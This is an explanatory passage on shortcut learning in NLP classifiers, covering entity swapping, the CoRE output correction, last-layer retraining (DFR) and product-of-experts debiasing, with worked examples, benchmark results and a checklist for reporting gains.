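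Greve and Sablica's named entity swapping exchanges names between similar passages instead of drawing them from a list. They tested it on 35 earnings calls from early 2018. They first removed the names of each company and its executives, then swapped the names of organisations and products between paired passages from different calls. On the passages with swaps, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right company 93.4% of the time before the swap and 60.2% afterwards. For GPT-4o, the figures were 88.8% and 56.4%.

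Both models could therefore still identify the company more than half the time. The experiment also measured anonymity rather than classifier accuracy, and one example shows why the two can differ. After spans were swapped between passages from the chip-design companies Cadence and Synopsys, both language models attributed each passage to the other company. A classifier that had learned to associate Synopsys with negative labels might then rate Cadence's passage too negatively. Swapping is more useful for breaking links between companies and labels across a whole training set than for making a single text neutral.

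### Limiting what a model can learn from a name

The variational method in the last row of the table keeps part of each name and replaces the rest with noise. It works as follows:

1. Take the numerical representation *x* of each word in a name.
2. Have a small network predict a mean and a spread from *x*, and draw a random representation *z* from that distribution.
3. Mix the two and give the result to the model:

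$$x' = (1-\beta)x + \beta z$$

4. Train the model on its usual task, with a penalty that pushes every name's distribution towards the same standard one.

Words outside the names stay unchanged. The penalty discourages the model from preserving details of a name, so it should keep only those that help enough with the task. Mensah and colleagues used β = 0.5. On TACRED, LUKE lost 0.7 points with the original names and gained 2.7 with replaced ones. On BioRED, it gained 4.3 points with the original names and 6.9 with replaced ones.

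Mensah and colleagues also interpret a small spread as a sign that the model relies on the name, but a swap test would check this more directly. Their method requires access to the model's internal representations, and they acknowledge that it doesn't extend easily to large language models.

### Subtracting the prediction from the names

CoRE, the correction that Wang and colleagues propose for relation extraction, leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its output. The model processes each sentence three times: in full, with everything masked except the names, and with everything masked. Each pass produces a score for every possible relation. The corrected scores are

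$$Y_{\text{final}} = Y_{\text{full}} - \lambda_1 Y_{\text{names}} - \lambda_2 Y_{\text{empty}}$$

Subtracting the names-only scores reduces the influence of the names, and subtracting the empty-input scores reduces the model's general preference for certain labels. Wang and colleagues choose the weight for each subtraction by trying values from −2 to 2 on validation data. When entity types are available, they also use those types to rule out impossible relations.

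Suppose the sentence is "Karin Holt works at Duke University", and the weights are λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.2. With invented scores:

| Relation | Full | Names only | Empty | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School attended | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Employer | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | **2.9** |
| No relation | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.15 |

The university's name had pushed the model towards "school attended", and the subtraction corrects this. The same subtraction can also change a right answer to a wrong one. For "Karin Holt (Duke University, 1998)", which probably gives her graduation year, the full scores might be 3.2 for "school attended" and 2.4 for "employer". The corrected scores would be 1.6 and 1.8, so CoRE would choose "employer".

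In one TACRED sentence, ShopperTrak estimates how many people visited shops in the US. IRE predicted that the company had its headquarters there, both from the full sentence and from the names alone. CoRE corrected the answer to "no relation".

Wang and colleagues tested CoRE on the full test sets and on the filtered ones, which contain only examples where the names alone lead the model to a wrong answer. The scores are macro F1:

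| Model and dataset | All: original | All: CoRE | Filtered: original | Filtered: CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE, TACRED | 58.8 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 69.3 |
| IRE, TACRED | 63.1 | 64.4 | 56.4 | 73.6 |
| LUKE, Re-TACRED | 80.2 | 81.6 | 65.3 | 83.1 |
| IRE, Re-TACRED | 81.5 | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.4 |

The gains on the full test sets are modest but credible. For LUKE on TACRED, most of the 2.9-point gain came from subtracting the names-only scores, since the score without that step was 59.5. The correction therefore worked better than hiding the names, which had lowered LUKE's score.

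The much larger gains on the filtered sets are almost certainly inflated, because the filter uses the same signal that CoRE subtracts. In every filtered example, the relation with the highest names-only score is wrong, so lowering that relation's score can only help. A rule that always rejects the names-only answer would never reject a correct answer on these sets, but on the full test set it would do so whenever the names-only answer is right.

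Another sign of this is that, with CoRE, both models score higher on the filtered examples than on all examples, although the filtered ones are supposed to be harder. A fairer test would replace the names with new ones and compare the models with and without CoRE on the same sentences.

### Retraining on balanced groups

A model may have learned the right evidence but give the shortcut too much weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows this with pictures of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The test images were grouped by bird type and background, and the trained network was 73.8% accurate on its worst group. Replacing the background with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy to 93.7%. The network had learned to recognise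 the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), has two stages:

1. Train the model normally on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set in which every combination of cue and label is equally common, without changing the rest of the model.

The second stage is just logistic regression on the features the model has already learned, so it takes little time. The difficulty is finding enough balanced data. In the Marlow example, the 1,000 headlines fall into four groups:

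| | Angry | Not angry |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow named | 40 | 10 |
| Marlow not named | 210 | 740 |

The smallest group has ten headlines, so a balanced set contains only 40. Kirichenko and colleagues make better use of the larger groups by drawing ten balanced sets and averaging the resulting weights. They also recommend using texts that the first stage didn't train on. A rare name may have no exceptions, so one would have to collect more texts or treat all rare names as a single cue.

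On the toxicity dataset CivilComments, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that useful features can disappear before the last layer, so they retrain the classifier on selected features from all layers instead. They report better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

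### Training against a cue-only model

A product of experts discourages the model from learning the shortcut in the first place. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model on the cue alone. They then train the main model in combination with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

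$$\hat p(c) \propto p_{\text{main}}(c) \times p_{\text{cue}}(c)$$

Training adjusts only the main model, which then works alone on new texts.

Suppose the cue-only model gives every headline about Marlow an 80% probability of anger. If the main model ignores her name and gives a probability of 50%, the combined probability is also 80%, which matches the share of her headlines that are angry. If the main model also learned to give her name 80%, the combined probability would rise to 94%, which is too high and would increase the training error. The main model therefore does better by learning to use the other words to tell which of her headlines are angry.

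The full derivation also divides by each label's overall frequency. Clark and colleagues leave this step out, partly because the labels in some of their datasets are equally common. The step would matter for emotion labels, because some are more common than others.

The method assumes that, once the label is known, the cue provides no further information about the rest of the text. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Clark and colleagues planted one marker that usually indicated the label and another that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first marker was random, an unbiased model would have given the indicated label a probability of 33%. The main model gave it 22.5%, because it had learned to cancel out the cue-only model. When the main model also learned how much weight to give the cue-only model for each text, the figure rose to 34.5%. On some other datasets,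 however, the main model then learned to ignore the cue-only model. Preventing this required an extra penalty. The researchers chose its strength using the test data, so those results are probably too favourable.

If nobody knows the cue, a deliberately weak model can replace the cue-only model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains one on the ordinary task without specifying any bias, and assumes it will learn the easy patterns. The risk is that some easy patterns, such as the link between "furious" and anger, are legitimate.

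### No method was best on both tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these methods using the cues that UNMASK had found and tested. Because each cue is a line of code, a program could form the balanced groups without people labelling which identities a comment mentions. These are BERT's accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Method | CivilComments, worst group | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 52.4% |
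| DFR, last layer only | **71.8%** | No gain |
| DFR, whole model | 67.0% | 56.8% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 64.7% | **65.0%** |

DFR was best on toxicity, and average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. It did not help on HANS, the set of sentence pairs that exposes the word-overlap shortcut. Both versions of the product of experts did much better there, and the difference between them is small compared with the variation between runs.

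Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the structure of the shortcuts explains the reversal. In CivilComments, identity terms are mainly linked to one label, so changing the last layer's weights can correct the problem. The inference cues are spread over three labels and involve both sentences, which may require changes deeper in the model. Names in headlines are more like the identity terms, so DFR is a reasonable method to try first, but nobody has tested it on headlines.

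Even the best method left much of the problem in place. On the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy rose from about 5% to only 37%. In a repeat of the editing test, DFR reduced the average shift in probability by 62%, so more than a third of the measured reliance remained.

### What a correction can cost

The most obvious drawback is lost information, as with the anonymised earnings calls. The loss is largest when researchers hide the span completely, but subtracting too much has the same effect.

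Correcting for one cue may also lead a model to rely more on another. *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (2023) gave image classifiers an artificial shortcut during training. The more a classifier relied on it, the less it relied on the real biased feature, such as a person's gender. The experiment was meant to reduce bias, but it suggests that cues can substitute for each other. Once "Marlow" is hidden, a headline classifier might rely more on "health ministry". The search for cues is therefore worth repeating after a correction, with swap tests on any new ones.

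Some corrections are unstable. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the original DFR recipe on BERT, accuracy on MultiNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs that differed only in their random starting points. RoBERTa stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. A different penalty on large weights, which they used for their main results, made BERT stable too.

In toxicity detection, a correction can reduce false alarms but let more abuse through. A product of experts built on UNMASK's cues was more accurate than versions built on simpler cue lists for non-toxic comments about each of eight identity groups, but less accurate for toxic comments about each group, by between 0.9 and 5.9 points. It could still improve on the uncorrected model, which did worst on toxic comments mentioning Christians. Accuracy on those comments rose from about 59% to 67.3% with the UNMASK version. Hiding identity terms can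 make a classifier miss many more insults, as in Khani and Liang's experiment. Average accuracy can conceal such losses, so someone has to decide how many missed insults are acceptable for each false alarm avoided.

### What a report of a gain should contain

A reader can judge a gain from hiding only if the report includes enough detail to check the main alternative explanations:

- **The hiding procedure:** who or what labelled the spans, how often the labels were wrong, the exact replacement, and whether the researchers retrained the classifier.
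- **The data:** the number of texts in each class, the dates they cover, and how the researchers divided them into training and test sets.
- **The size of the gain:** both scores, an interval for the difference, and the number of texts that each version alone got right.
- **The search behind it:** every span and model tested, the number of training runs, and any runs that failed.
- **The controls:** scores with a random span hidden, with only the span visible, and with only the pattern of placeholders visible.
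- **The evidence for a shortcut:** the suspected cue, how often it occurs with each label, and how far predictions move when only the cue changes.
- **The chosen remedy:** its effect on ordinary texts, on texts with new names and on each affected group, with false alarms and missed cases listed separately, and the data used to tune it.

Researchers should also publish the prediction for every test text with and without the span. Anyone could then count the disagreements, calculate the interval and look up the headlines where removing the name changed the prediction.
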